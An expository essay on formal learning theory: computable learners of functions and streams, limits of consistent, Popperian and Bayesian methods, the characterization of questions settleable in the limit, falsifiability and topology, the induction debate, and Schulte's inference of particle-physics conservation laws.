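Suppose that program 10 generates the stream. The method may fail to answer or answer wrongly on any of the first 1,024 bits, but after that it always answers, because program 10 is among those it runs. Each wrong answer eliminates a program, and by the millionth bit the method has considered only about twenty programs. So it fails on at most about 1,044 of the first million bits, or roughly one in a thousand, and this rate keeps falling towards zero, as it does for every computable stream.

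Putnam's construction doesn't rule this out, because it needs the method's answer at every step, and the method may never give one. Podnieks's method may go on making occasional mistakes forever, so it doesn't learn every computable stream in the stricter sense. Even so, it does much better than enumeration. Belot shows that for any computable learner that works by enumeration, there is a computable stream on which its long-run error rate is not below one half.

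### Two learnable classes with an unlearnable union

Let one class contain all the self-describing functions and another contain every function whose values are 0 from some point on. The second class is also easy to learn. The learner conjectures that the function matches the data up to the last nonzero value seen so far and is 0 after that. Once the function's last nonzero value has appeared, the conjecture is correct and never changes.

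No computable learner can learn both classes together. Suppose one could. (We can assume that it responds to any finite data, since any learner can be replaced by one that does.) We write a program that begins by printing its own number *e* and then repeats the following steps:

1. Note the learner's conjecture on the values printed so far.
2. Consider two ways of continuing: with 0s forever, or with a 1 and then 0s forever. Feed the learner longer and longer beginnings of both until its conjecture changes on one of them.
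3. Print the values that made the conjecture change, and return to step 1.

Step 2 always ends. Both continuations are 0 from some point on, so the learner must eventually conjecture a correct program for each. The two functions differ, so these programs differ too, and at least one isn't the conjecture noted in step 1. The program therefore prints infinitely many values, and the function it computes is self-describing because its first value is *e*. But the learner changes its conjecture infinitely often on this function, so it doesn't learn the function.

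For example, a learner might combine the two methods by conjecturing "0 from now on" when the latest value is 0, and program *f*(0) otherwise. The steps then produce *e*, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and the learner switches between its two kinds of conjecture forever.

A better learner would stay with program *f*(0) as long as that program agreed with the data. But program *f*(0) may compute for a very long time before giving its next value, or may never give one. If the data are all 0s in the meantime, the learner has to decide whether to keep waiting. It can fail on a function that is 0 from some point on if it waits forever, or on a self-describing function if it gives up too easily.

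So a problem can be solvable under either of two sets of background assumptions, but not when the learner knows only that one or the other holds. This can't happen with two classes of functions that each fit on a computable list. *Theory Union*, a file of computer-checked proofs, includes a proof that the two classes together also fit on such a list, made by taking functions from the two lists in turn. Without limits on computability, the same reasoning applies to any two countable classes.

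The same file shows that unions are also a problem for a learner allowed only one conjecture. It can identify the function that is always 0, since there is nothing to find out. It can also identify any function that is 0 except at one place, by waiting for the exception. It can't do both, because it would have to decide at some point that no exception was coming. This is the raven problem, and a more powerful computer would not help here.

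Unions can also cause failures in language generation, where the learner only has to produce new strings of the language. In *On Union-Closedness of Language Generation*, Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues (2025) examined uncountable classes and found that generation can be possible for each of two classes but not for their union. For functions, at least, if a computer can learn the union of each pair of three classes, it can learn the union of all three. On every function in these classes, at least two of the three paired learners succeed, and another program can compare their conjectures.

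### The cost of always agreeing with the data

A learner is *consistent* if each program it conjectures reproduces all the data so far. Learning by enumeration is always consistent. But in 1976 Rolf Wiehagen pointed out that a computer can learn some classes only if it is allowed to conjecture programs that fail to reproduce past data, even though such programs can't be right.

In one such class, each function has only finitely many values above 1, and the last of these is the number of a program that computes the whole function. A learner can succeed by always conjecturing the program whose number is the latest value above 1. After the data 7, 0, 1, it conjectures program 7 without checking that program 7 produces those values. Its conjectures may be wrong for a long time, but it settles on a correct program once the last value above 1 has appeared.

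No consistent computable learner can learn this class. Any finite data can begin a function in the class, because we can follow them with the number of a program that prints those data, then its own number, then 0s. The learner must therefore be consistent on all finite data. After any data, its conjecture if the next value is 0 must differ from its conjecture if the next value is 1, since no program gives both values. At least one of the two values therefore makes it change its current conjecture. We can write a program that prints its own number and then always adds a 0 or 1 that changes the learner's conjecture. The resulting function belongs to the class, but the learner keeps changing its conjecture forever.

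The consistent learner fails because it must check that each conjecture agrees with past data before making it, and this check can take arbitrarily long. A learner does better if it may make a conjecture before checking it.

Requiring consistency can also obstruct the testing of a single hypothesis. Kelly and Schulte (1995), in *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*, call a method of testing consistent if it rejects the hypothesis as soon as the data contradict it. One of their examples is the hypothesis that observation number *n* is 0 whenever program *n* halts. A computer can refute this hypothesis whenever it is false, by running program *n* for each *n* where the observation is 1 and rejecting the hypothesis if any of these programs halts. The rejection may come long after the data first contradicted the hypothesis. A computable method that rejected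 it at once, and didn't go on rejecting it when it was true, could be used to solve the halting problem.

Their most striking example is a hypothesis that makes a definite prediction for every observation. Informally, the hypothesis is that the data stream lists every statement of arithmetic, correctly marks each one true or false, and gives the smallest counterexample to each general statement it marks false. No computer can calculate these predictions, even in the limit, because the set of truths of arithmetic lies beyond every level of limit computability.

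A computer can nevertheless refute the hypothesis by comparing the entries with one another. It can check simple statements, such as "2 + 2 = 5", by calculation. If the stream marks "every number has property P" as true, the computer looks at the later entries for "0 has property P", "1 has property P" and so on. If one of them is marked false, the stream contradicts itself and the hypothesis is wrong. If they are all marked true but the general statement is false, then one of these simpler entries must be wrong, and the computer can test it in the same way. The statements get simpler each time, so the computer eventually reaches an error it can detect by calculation.

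The method may need future observations to detect that the data it already has contradict the hypothesis, because in general no finite calculation from those data, however long, would be enough.

A consistent method can't do this, even if it can use answers to the halting problem or to any harder problem in the series described above. Suppose a consistent method didn't permanently reject the hypothesis when it was true. We could then find the correct entry for the hundredth statement by searching through all finite sequences of more than a hundred entries until we found one the method didn't reject. A consistent method rejects every sequence with a mistake in it, so the hundredth entry of this sequence would be correct. We could find every truth of arithmetic this way, which is impossible.

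This matters for Bayesians, because the rules of probability require them to give a hypothesis probability 0 as soon as the data contradict it. Kelly and Schulte conclude that no Bayesian method at any of these levels can be sure to approach probability 1 when the arithmetic hypothesis is true and 0 when it is false, even though an ordinary program can refute the hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this to show that Bayesian updating leaves no room for "wait and see more" as a scientific strategy.

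The lesson is correct, but these examples don't show that it has much practical importance. Kelly and Schulte ask whether any hypothesis of real interest to science behaves like the arithmetic one. They also prove that the arithmetic example depends on having infinitely many possible observations at each stage, which it has because a counterexample can be any number. If an instrument can show only a thousand readings, and a computer can refute a hypothesis that predicts every reading, a computer can also calculate the predictions. It runs the refutation method on all possible sequences of readings, up to later and later stages, until the surviving sequences agree on the reading in question. For hypotheses that leave some readings open, such as the one about programs that halt, a delay may still be unavoidable.

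### Popperian learners

Learning theorists call a learner *Popperian* if every program it conjectures is total, whatever data it receives. The name comes from the idea that scientific hypotheses should be refutable. Suppose a learner conjectures a program that gives no value for input 50. The conjecture is wrong, because the true function has a value there, but no observation contradicts it. The learner could wait forever for a prediction to compare with the observed value.

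Popperian learners can learn only what can be learned by enumeration. We can feed a Popperian learner every finite sequence of data and write down all the programs it names. These programs are all total, so they form a computable list that includes every function the learner can learn.

We can relax the requirement so that conjectures must be total only when the data come from a function in the class. The learner for self-describing functions then qualifies, because program *f*(0) is total for every *f* in that class. *Some classical results in inductive inference of recursive functions*, a collection of computer-checked proofs, shows that the relaxed requirement is still stricter than consistency, and that consistency is stricter than no requirement at all. A learner whose conjectures are total can test them against the data and replace any that fail, so it can always be made consistent.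 The table shows which of the three example classes a computer can learn under each requirement.

| Requirement | 0 from some point on | Self-describing | Last value above 1 names the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjectures total on all data (Popperian) | Yes | No | No |
| Conjectures total on data from the class | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conjectures consistent on data from the class | Yes | Yes | No |
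| None | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The name "Popperian" is slightly misleading. Popper required that some possible observation contradict a theory, but not that a computer be able to derive all of the theory's predictions. Kelly and Schulte's arithmetic hypothesis is refutable although no computer can derive its predictions. A Popperian learner conjectures only theories whose predictions a computer can derive, which makes each conjecture easy to test but prevents the learner from learning some learnable functions.

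### How confident a computable Bayesian can be

Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* (*Journal of Philosophical Logic*, 2025) compares Bayesian learners with other computable methods for predicting binary streams. A method learns a stream if, from some point on, it always makes a prediction and is never wrong. A Bayesian learner starts with a *prior*, which gives a positive probability to every finite sequence of bits, and predicts whichever next bit is more probable.

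For any computable prediction method, Belot constructs a computable prior that makes exactly the same predictions. Given some data, we start by assigning each possible next bit a probability of 1/2, then run the method. If it predicts 0 after three steps of computation, we raise the probability of 0 to 0.5001. If it takes six steps, we raise it only to 0.5000001. If the method never answers, the probability stays at 1/2. We can calculate these probabilities as accurately as we like without knowing whether the method will answer, because a late answer barely changes them.

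Computable Bayesians can match any computable learner, even on self-describing streams. A binary stream is self-describing if the number of 0s before its first 1 is the number of a program that generates it. But the Bayesian constructed to match a learner is hardly more confident after a million correct predictions than at the start.

Some computable priors do better. If we have a computable list of streams and give them weights of 9/10, 9/100, 9/1000 and so on, then the probability of the correct next bit approaches 1 on every stream in the list. Belot proves that this kind of confidence is possible only for classes that fit on a computable list. His proof turns a confident Bayesian into a method that always answers:

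1. Choose a threshold between 1/2 and 1 that the prior never gives exactly as the probability that the next bit is 0. Such a threshold always exists, and a diagonal argument provides a computable one.
2. Predict 0 if the probability of 0 is above the threshold, and 1 if it is below. Because the two numbers are never equal, a close enough approximation always shows which is larger.
3. If the probability of the correct bit approaches 1, these predictions are eventually always right.
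4. For every finite sequence of bits, write down the stream that begins with it and continues as the method predicts. This gives a computable list. It contains every stream that the method learns, because each such stream follows the predictions after the method's last mistake.

The argument works for any threshold above 1/2, even 0.500001, as long as the prior's probability for the likelier next bit eventually stays above it. So if a computable Bayesian learns a class that doesn't fit on a computable list, then for any margin there is a stream in the class on which its probabilities come within that margin of 1/2 infinitely often. For example, a computable Bayesian that learns all the self-describing streams must sometimes be almost undecided about the next bit, however much data it has seen.

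A learner who is certain that the stream is computable would want to give probability 1 to the set of computable streams. There are only countably many computable streams, so her prior would be a weighted mixture of individual streams. Belot proves that no learner with a computable prior of this kind can learn all the self-describing streams.

To see why, imagine two players who take turns adding bits to a sequence. The second player wants the Bayesian to make infinitely many mistakes. On each turn, he searches for a continuation of the sequence after which she makes a prediction, adds that continuation, and then adds the opposite of the bit she predicts. The search always succeeds, because at least one stream in her mixture continues the sequence, and she eventually predicts every stream in her mixture correctly. The first player adds *k* 0s followed by a 1 on every turn. Both players follow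 programs, so the resulting stream is computable. Since a program can refer to its own number, we can choose *k* so that program *k* generates this stream. The stream is then self-describing, and the Bayesian never learns it.

To learn the self-describing streams, she therefore has to give some probability to streams that she knows are impossible. Belot presents this as a dilemma in which the learner must either use a prior that conflicts with what she knows or give up learning some of what a computer can learn.

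Bayesians can match any computable method, but the matching prior copies the predictions of a method that someone has already found, so it doesn't help anyone find one. Its probabilities are also a poor guide to action, because they stay close to 1/2 even if they always favour the right bit. Someone deciding whether to bet at odds of three to one needs to know whether the next bit is 51% or 99% likely to be a 1.

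## Falsifiability and the questions that can be settled in the limit, 1989 to 2015

Some limits on learning apply even to methods that no computer could carry out. For example, no method of any kind converges uniformly in the raven problem. In *Convergence to the Truth and Nothing but the Truth*, Kelly and Glymour (1989) asked under what conditions inquiry can eventually answer every clear question, for both computable and uncomputable methods.

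Kelly and Glymour returned to the question in "Thoroughly Modern Meno", a chapter of Earman's *Inference, Explanation, and Other Frustrations* (1992). In Plato's dialogue, Meno asks Socrates how he would recognize the truth about virtue if he doesn't already know it. If Socrates must announce the correct generalization when he finds it, and must never announce a false one, Meno is right that he can't succeed. Any finite evidence that agrees with a generalization also agrees with some possible world in which it is false. If Socrates only has to settle on the truth, without announcing it, he can succeed with some questions but not others.

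Glymour and Kelly classified questions by the logical language needed to state them. If the language has only the terms "raven" and "black", everything belongs to one of four kinds, such as black ravens and nonblack things that aren't ravens. The complete truth then depends only on which kinds exist. A learner can conjecture that the only kinds that exist are those observed so far. Once every existing kind has appeared, this conjecture is right and never changes.

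If the language can also express that two things are identical, it can be used to state how many things there are, as in "there are at most seven ravens". To find the complete truth, a learner would have to settle on the exact number of ravens if there are finitely many, and otherwise on "infinitely many". Gold's proof about positive data shows that no method can do this. But a learner can settle each statement separately, by accepting "there are at most seven ravens" until an eighth appears, and doing the same for every other number. The learner eventually judges any given statement correctly from then on, but may never reach a time after which all its judgments are correct.

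### The characterization theorem

A more general theorem applies to questions in any language. Suppose we can number the possible answers H₁, H₂, H₃ and so on, and exactly one of them is correct on each possible data stream. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the theorem as follows, and refers to Kelly's 1996 book *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* for a proof:

**Some method converges to the true hypothesis in the limit if and only if each hypothesis is a finite or countable union of refutable hypotheses.**

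"Countable" means we can number the refutable pieces 1, 2, 3 and so on. "Union" means the hypothesis is correct on exactly the streams where at least one of its pieces is correct. The method doesn't have to be computable.

To prove that such pieces are enough, we put the pieces of all the hypotheses into one list and use learning by enumeration, but return the hypothesis that contains the first piece that the data have not contradicted. As with the ravens, the data eventually contradict every piece before the first true one, and from then on the method returns the true hypothesis.

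To prove that the pieces are necessary, suppose that a method M converges. For each hypothesis H and each number *n*, let Rₙ be the set of possible streams on which M returns H after every observation from the *n*th on. A stream belongs to some Rₙ exactly when M eventually settles on H. Because M converges, this happens exactly when H is correct, so H is the union of R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on. Each Rₙ is refutable, because on any stream outside it M returns something other than H at some point from the *n*th observation on, and the data up to that point contradict Rₙ.

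The theorem assumes that we can number the hypotheses. If we can number the possible observations, this assumption excludes no question that a method could settle, because there are then only countably many finite sequences of data and a method returns at most one hypothesis for each. A method therefore cannot settle a question with uncountably many possible answers. For example, a limiting frequency can be any real number from 0 to 1, and there are too many of these to list, so neither Reichenbach's straight rule nor any other method can always settle on the exact value.

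### Swans with exceptions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example about swans to show that waiting for a refutation is not always a good strategy. Suppose that every swan is white or black, and that either all but finitely many are white ("almost all white") or all but finitely many are black ("almost all black"). No finite number of observed swans can refute either hypothesis. If an inquirer has seen 100 white swans and 50 black ones, either group could be the exceptions. Someone who starts with "almost all white" and keeps it until the data contradict it will keep it forever, even if every later swan is black.

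But each hypothesis can be divided into refutable pieces. "Almost all white" is the union of "at most 0 swans are black", "at most 1 swan is black" and so on, and observing *n* + 1 black swans refutes "at most *n*". "Almost all black" has matching pieces about white swans. We can list the pieces alternately, beginning with "at most 0 black", "at most 0 white", "at most 1 black" and "at most 1 white". The table shows what the resulting method does on a stream that contains three white swans.

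| Swan | Colour | First piece not yet contradicted | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | At most 0 black | Almost all white |
| 2 | Black | At most 1 black | Almost all white |
| 3 | Black | At most 1 white | Almost all black |
| 4 | White | At most 2 black | Almost all white |
| 5 | White | At most 2 black | Almost all white |
| 6 | Black | At most 3 black | Almost all white |
| 7 and later | Black | At most 3 white | Almost all black |

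The method conjectures that almost all swans have the colour of the majority seen so far, or white if there is a tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more cautious rule, which changes its conjecture only when more than 70% of the observed swans have the other colour. On this stream the cautious rule conjectures "almost all white" after the first swan and doesn't switch to "almost all black" until the eleventh, when eight of the eleven swans are black. Both rules converge because the exceptions eventually run out, and the share of non-exceptional swans then approaches 100%.

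The list has to alternate because, if all the pieces about black swans came first, the method would allow one more exception after every black swan and never reach the pieces about white swans. With the alternating list, "almost all white" can still allow more exceptions, but the method checks the rival hypothesis each time.

### Finitely many or infinitely many black swans

Now suppose that any sequence of white and black swans is possible, and ask whether finitely many or infinitely many swans are black. No method can settle this question in the limit. Given any method, we can build a stream that defeats it:

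1. Present one or more black swans, until the method returns "infinitely many".
2. Present one or more white swans, until the method returns "finitely many".
3. Go back to step 1.

The method fails in all three possible cases. If step 1 ever goes on forever, infinitely many swans are black, but the method never again outputs "infinitely many". If step 2 ever goes on forever, only finitely many swans are black, but the method never again outputs "finitely many". If every step ends, infinitely many swans are black, but the method keeps going back to "finitely many".

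Schulte and Juhl (1996), in *Epistemology, Reliable Inquiry and Topology*, give the same argument for the question of whether there are finitely many kinds of elementary particle. Their data are physicists' annual reports on whether they have discovered a new kind. A similar data stream prevents any method from deciding whether every particle has a partner. We present a particle without a partner until the method outputs "no", then supply the partner until it outputs "yes", and repeat with another particle. Questions like this, which combine "every" with "there is", are among those that Glymour and Kelly found no method could settle, even one statement at a time.

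By the characterization theorem, the two hypotheses about black swans cannot both be countable unions of refutable ones. "Finitely many" is the union of the refutable hypotheses "at most *n*", so "infinitely many" is not such a union. A method can therefore settle on "finitely many" if and only if that is true. One such method returns "finitely many" when the latest swan is white and "infinitely many" when it is black. But if there are infinitely many swans of each colour, this method switches back and forth forever.

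The argument shows only that every method fails on some possible stream, not that anything in nature is trying to mislead us. Someone who considers such streams too far-fetched to matter can exclude them by adding a background assumption. If we assume that all but finitely many items in the stream are the same colour, then "finitely many black" is equivalent to "almost all white", and "infinitely many black" to "almost all black". We have already seen two methods that settle that question.

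Each example so far has had either a method that succeeds or a strategy for building a stream that defeats every method. Schulte and Juhl report that whether this is true of every hypothesis depends on which axioms of set theory we accept. If we accept two common ones, the axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis, some hypothesis has neither. If we instead accept the axiom of determinacy, which contradicts the axiom of choice, every hypothesis has one or the other.

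### Falsifiable hypotheses and refutable hypotheses

Popper called a hypothesis falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. "The first swan is white" is falsifiable, but once the first swan turns out to be white, no later observation can contradict it. Schulte and Juhl therefore define a stronger property, calling a hypothesis *always falsifiable* if, whatever the data so far, further observations could contradict it.

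Even a hypothesis that is always falsifiable may not be refutable. Suppose swans may be white, black or grey, and consider the hypothesis "no swan is grey, but at least one is black". It is always falsifiable, because a grey swan could contradict it at any time. But if all swans are white, the hypothesis is false and the data never contradict it, because a black swan could still appear. The same is true of "there are exactly 37 kinds of elementary particle" if there are really only 36.

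Conversely, the tautology "every swan is grey or not grey" is not falsifiable, but it counts as refutable because it is never false. In the table, any sequence of the three colours is possible. A hypothesis is *decidable in the limit* if some method can settle whether it is true.

| Hypothesis | Falsifiable | Always falsifiable | Refutable | Decidable in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All swans are white | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
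| The first swan is white | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Every swan is grey or not grey | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| No swan is grey, but at least one is black | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Some swan is not white | No | No | No | Yes |
| Only finitely many swans are black | No | No | No | No |

A method can decide in the limit whether no swan is grey but at least one is black. It can answer "false" until a black swan appears and "true" after that, but if a grey swan ever appears, it answers "false" from then on. Popper wanted to separate science from pseudoscience, so he didn't need a criterion that matches any of the other columns. But a scientist who insists on falsifiable theories because she expects to find out when they are wrong needs them to be refutable, not just falsifiable.

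Both properties also allow a hypothesis to go untested for any length of time. Dale (2022) raises this objection to always falsifiable hypotheses in *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing*. One of his examples amounts to the hypothesis that every even-numbered swan is white, which allows odd-numbered swans to be any colour. An observer who sees a thousand odd-numbered swans first has not tested it. Dale proposes a stricter requirement, that there be a number *d* such that, for any choice of more than *d* swans, some combination of colours would contradict the hypothesis. "At most three swans are black" meets this requirement with *d* = 3, since any four swans would contradict it if they were all black. Any four swans therefore test this hypothesis, but they may not contradict it even if it is false.

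### When conjecture and refutation converges

Popper's conjecture and refutation becomes learning by enumeration when applied to a fixed list of hypotheses. It converges if and only if, whichever hypothesis is true, the data eventually contradict every hypothesis ahead of it on the list. This is guaranteed if all the hypotheses are refutable. It can also happen when one isn't, as in the raven problem with "not all ravens are black" listed last.

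With the exceptional swans, neither order works because the data never contradict either hypothesis. Schulte and Juhl mention a similar problem about a coin whose limiting frequency of heads must be 1/4 or 3/4. Choosing the value closer to the observed frequency converges, but waiting for a refutation doesn't. They conclude that conjecture and refutation can hinder discovery.

That is true if we apply conjecture and refutation to the hypotheses we are interested in. But the proof of the characterization theorem applies it to the refutable pieces. So if any method can settle a question, conjecture and refutation can settle it with a suitable list of pieces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with the work of the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who described how scientists add auxiliary assumptions to a general theory to get testable claims. This partly vindicates Popper, although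 the method doesn't need his advice to prefer bold theories, since it converges with the pieces in any order, as long as each has a finite position in the list.

### Verifiable hypotheses as open sets

*Topology* is the branch of mathematics that studies limits and continuity without relying on distances. A topology on a collection of points is a choice of certain sets of points, which mathematicians call *open*, that obeys three rules. If the points are the possible data streams, the verifiable hypotheses obey all three:

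- **Any union of open sets is open.** If at least one of several verifiable hypotheses is true, the data eventually verify that one, and so verify that at least one is true. This also works for infinitely many hypotheses.
- **The intersection of finitely many open sets is open.** If finitely many verifiable hypotheses are all true, the data eventually verify each of them, and the last verification completes the set.
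- **The set of all points and the empty set are open.** A hypothesis that is correct on every possible stream needs no data to verify it. A hypothesis that is correct on none is never true, so it never needs verifying.

The second rule doesn't extend to infinite intersections. "Raven 1 is black", "raven 2 is black" and so on are each verifiable, but together they amount to "all ravens are black", which isn't verifiable because there is always another raven to check.

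The refutable hypotheses are the complements of the verifiable ones and correspond to what topologists call *closed* sets, which contain all their *limit points*. Schulte and Juhl explain that a stream is a limit point of a hypothesis if no finite part of the stream contradicts the hypothesis. The all-black stream is a limit point of "not all ravens are black" because streams whose first nonblack raven is the tenth, the hundredth or the thousandth agree with it for longer and longer. In the same way, 0 is a limit point of the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Since "not all ravens are black" is false on the all-black stream, the hypothesis lacks one of its limit points and so isn't refutable. Schulte and Juhl find the same structure in an argument by the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus that we can't establish a universal claim by reviewing only some of the particular cases.

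Philosophers can also use theorems from topology directly. Suppose that swans are white or black, that every sequence of colours is possible, and that the data always eventually verify or contradict a given hypothesis. Then some fixed number of swans is always enough to settle the hypothesis, which means that convergence is uniform. Otherwise, arbitrarily long sequences of swans would leave the hypothesis open. Only two colours are possible for the first swan, so at least one of them begins arbitrarily long sequences of this kind. The same is true of the second swan, given that choice for the first, and so on. Following these choices forever gives an infinite sequence that never settles the hypothesis, which contradicts the assumption.

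The topological approach applies to increasingly precise measurements of a quantity as well as to sequences of separate objects. Each observation is then an interval that contains the true value. "The value is greater than 5" is verifiable because, if it is true, a precise enough measurement will give an interval entirely above 5. "The value is exactly 5" is refutable but not verifiable.

Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets generalized the characterization theorem in 2015. Their paper *On the Solvability of Inductive Problems* (2016) treats a hypothesis as a set of possible states of the world instead of a set of data streams. The difference matters when one state can produce many streams. Suppose a learner with positive data knows a language is either {0} or {0, 1}. The learner can solve this problem by conjecturing {0} until a 1 appears, then switching to {0, 1}. But the hypothesis that the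 language is {0, 1} isn't refutable, since the learner may not have seen the 1 yet. It also can't be split into smaller pieces, because it contains only one state. The theorem about refutable pieces therefore fails if we apply it to states.

Baltag and colleagues instead use *locally closed* pieces. A hypothesis is locally closed if it is equivalent to a verifiable hypothesis and a refutable one taken together. For example, "exactly two swans are black" combines "at least two swans are black", which is verifiable, with "at most two swans are black", which is refutable. Once two black swans have appeared, the data will contradict the hypothesis if it is false. Baltag and colleagues prove that some method converges to the true answer if and only if there are at most countably many possible answers and each is a union of at most countably many locally closed pieces that don't overlap.

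"Almost all white" splits this way into "exactly 0 swans are black", "exactly 1 swan is black" and so on. In general, if a hypothesis is the union of refutable pieces R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on, we can remove the overlaps by taking R₁, then R₂ without R₁, then R₃ without R₁ or R₂, and so on. Each new piece is locally closed, because it combines a refutable hypothesis with the denial of finitely many refutable ones.

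Angluin's tell-tales fit the same pattern. If T is a tell-tale for a language L, "the language contains all of T" is verifiable and "the language contains nothing outside L" is refutable. L is the only language in the class that satisfies both, so the hypothesis that the language is L is locally closed.

Baltag and colleagues used their theorem to study a standard model of rational belief revision. In this model, a person ranks the possible states by plausibility and believes whatever is true in all the sufficiently plausible states that fit the data. They proved that a person who revises beliefs this way can solve every problem that any method can solve, if the ranking suits the problem.

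The ranking can give a person beliefs that cannot all be true. Suppose that the unknown state is a whole number, and each observation gives an upper bound such as "at most 12". If the number is 7, the data eventually include "at most 7", but they never rule out 0 to 6. To settle on 7, the person must find 7 more plausible than any smaller number, and likewise for every other number. So before any data arrive, she believes that the number is greater than 0, greater than 1, greater than 2 and so on forever, although no number satisfies all these beliefs. Baltag and colleagues accept such rankings because some solvable problems cannot be solved without them.

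### The objection from background assumptions

All these theorems take the set of possible streams as given. If the actual stream isn't in that set, they guarantee nothing. A critic can therefore ask what justifies an inquirer's background assumptions. If the inquirer appeals to past experience, she faces Hume's problem of induction again.

Kaiser (2018), in *Sur le problème de l'induction*, describes an exchange in which this objection was central. In 2010 the philosopher Daniel Steel argued that formal learning theory answers Hume. He considered the simple case in which an inquirer wants to know whether a universal generalization is true. Under Steel's principle of induction, she should accept the generalization after some number of positive instances and reject it if a counterexample appears. He argued that a method converges in this case if and only if it follows the principle. Since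 the proof is deductive, he concluded that it justifies the principle without circularity.

In *No answer to Hume*, Howson (2011) replied that formal learning theory can't answer Hume even in principle. As Kaiser reports the objection, Steel's proof requires the true hypothesis to be one of those under consideration. Suppose an inquirer considers only hypotheses on which emeralds are green up to some date and blue afterwards. If all emeralds are in fact green, she will never reach the truth, even if she follows the principle of induction. Howson held that stipulating that the true hypothesis is among those considered begs the question. Steel answered that changing the hypotheses considered changes the problem, and that his claim concerned only a generalization and its negation. Kaiser thinks this avoids the objection without answering it. He proposes that inquirers always consider a hypothesis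 together with its negation, since logic guarantees that one of the two is true.

Kaiser's proposal works for some questions. "All observed ravens are black" and its negation together cover every possible sequence of colours, so the generalizing method needs no assumption about which colours will appear. Similarly, an inquirer with any finite number of refutable hypotheses can add "none of these" and choose it once the data have contradicted all the others.

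But covering every possibility isn't always enough. "Finitely many swans are black" and "infinitely many swans are black" are each other's negations, and no method can settle which is true. The same problem arises if an inquirer lists "exactly 0 swans are black", "exactly 1 swan is black" and so on, and then adds "none of these", which means infinitely many are black. In such cases, a method can converge only if the inquirer excludes some streams, and she can't justify that on logical grounds alone.

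Investigating the assumption itself may not help. The method for exceptional swans assumes that one colour has only finitely many exceptions. We can defeat any method that tries to settle whether this is true by presenting white and black swans alternately until the method returns "false", then only white swans until it returns "true", and repeating. So the inquirer would need a further assumption to settle whether the original one is true.

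Glymour and Kelly suggest using our current conjectures on some questions as background knowledge for others, and reconsidering those other questions if the conjectures turn out to be wrong. This is a plausible description of science, but it makes any guarantee of success no more reliable than the conjectures it rests on. They also consider the advice to choose methods that work under the weakest possible assumptions. In Gold's model of learning from positive data, this advice doesn't help. For any method that identifies even one infinite language, another identifies all the same languages and at least one more, so someone who kept switching to better methods would never finish.

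The usual reply to the objection is that the theorems are conditional. They show that if the actual stream is one the inquirer considers possible, her method will find the truth, and proving this requires no induction. Kelly, on his academic home page *Kevin T. Kelly*, compares the position with theoretical computer science, where a proof that no other procedure could do better is enough to justify a procedure. No method is guaranteed to find the truth about the ravens without ever being wrong, and Kelly thinks this justifies scientists in reversing their opinions as they gain experience.

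This is a good answer to anyone who faults induction for being fallible, but it doesn't show whether the streams the inquirer has excluded are impossible. If she wrongly assumes that all but finitely many swans are the same colour, the majority method may keep changing its answer forever, and she will never have enough data to prove her assumption wrong.

The reply also does not help her choose between methods that both converge, such as the majority rule and the 70% rule for the exceptional swans.

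## Applying the model to real scientific problems, 1994 to 2009

Between 1994 and 2009, philosophers and computer scientists applied the model to questions that scientists study. They asked which reactions among elementary particles are possible, how the mind divides its work among separate systems, and which variables cause which.

### Conservation laws in particle physics

When particles collide or decay, they can turn into other particles. The data are the reactions physicists observe. A hypothesis divides all conceivable reactions into possible and impossible ones, and it is correct if the reactions it allows are exactly the ones that eventually appear in the data stream.

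Schulte (2001), in *Inferring Conservation Laws in Particle Physics*, proves that no method can always find the correct hypothesis without further assumptions. The proof is similar to Gold's argument about positive data. It concerns how many pions, a kind of short-lived particle, a collision between two protons can produce. However many pions physicists have seen, a later collision could produce one more.

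Physicists avoid the problem by assuming that conservation laws govern the reactions. Each law assigns every type of particle a fixed amount of some quantity, such as electric charge, and requires the total to be the same before and after a reaction. Suppose two protons collide and produce two protons and a neutral pion. The protons contribute equally to both sides, so the pion must carry 0 of every conserved quantity. Extra pions therefore can't violate any conservation law, so this one observation is enough to conclude that two protons can produce any number of them if they have enough energy.

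Physicists also assume that every reaction the laws permit will eventually happen. They jokingly call this Gell-Mann's totalitarian principle, after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann: "anything which is not prohibited is compulsory". It corresponds to the assumption that any nonblack raven will eventually turn up.

Schulte (2008), in *How Particle Physics Cut Nature At Its Joints*, studies a method that conjectures laws permitting all the observed reactions and forbidding as many others as possible. To see how it works, imagine four particles A, B, C and D, and suppose physicists have observed A → B + C and C + C → D. If the particles carry amounts *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* of a conserved quantity, then *a* = *b* + *c* and 2*c* = *d*. We can choose *b* and *c* freely, and the equations determine the rest. Two choices give the following quantities:

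| Quantity | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (*b* = 1, *c* = 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Y (*b* = 0, *c* = 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Every other conserved quantity is a combination of X and Y, so adding one would not rule out any more reactions. The method predicts that A + C → B + D is possible, although nobody has seen it, because the reaction leaves the total of X at 1 and the total of Y at 2. Any conservation law that permits the two observed reactions must also permit this one, because it is their sum with a C cancelled from each side. The method forbids A → B + D because that reaction would raise the total of Y from 1 to 2.

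If physicists later observe A → B + D after all, then *a* = *b* + *d*. Together with the earlier equations, this makes *c* and *d* both 0, so only X remains. Each such unexpected reaction removes at least one independent quantity, so the method can change its predictions only finitely many times.

In general, we can write a reaction as a list of numbers *r*, with particles that go in counted as positive and particles that come out as negative. A → B + C becomes (1, −1, −1, 0). A quantity *q* is conserved if

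Σ *q*(*i*) *r*(*i*) = 0,

where the sum runs over the types of particle. The method permits exactly those reactions that we can get by multiplying observed reactions by numbers and adding the results.

Schulte applied the method to 205 known reactions among 193 types of particle. It produced laws that permit and forbid exactly the same reactions as five laws in the Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics. Those five laws say that electric charge, baryon number, electron number, muon number and tau number are conserved. Baryon number counts protons, neutrons and similar particles, and the last three numbers each count one family of lighter particles, with antiparticles counted as negative.

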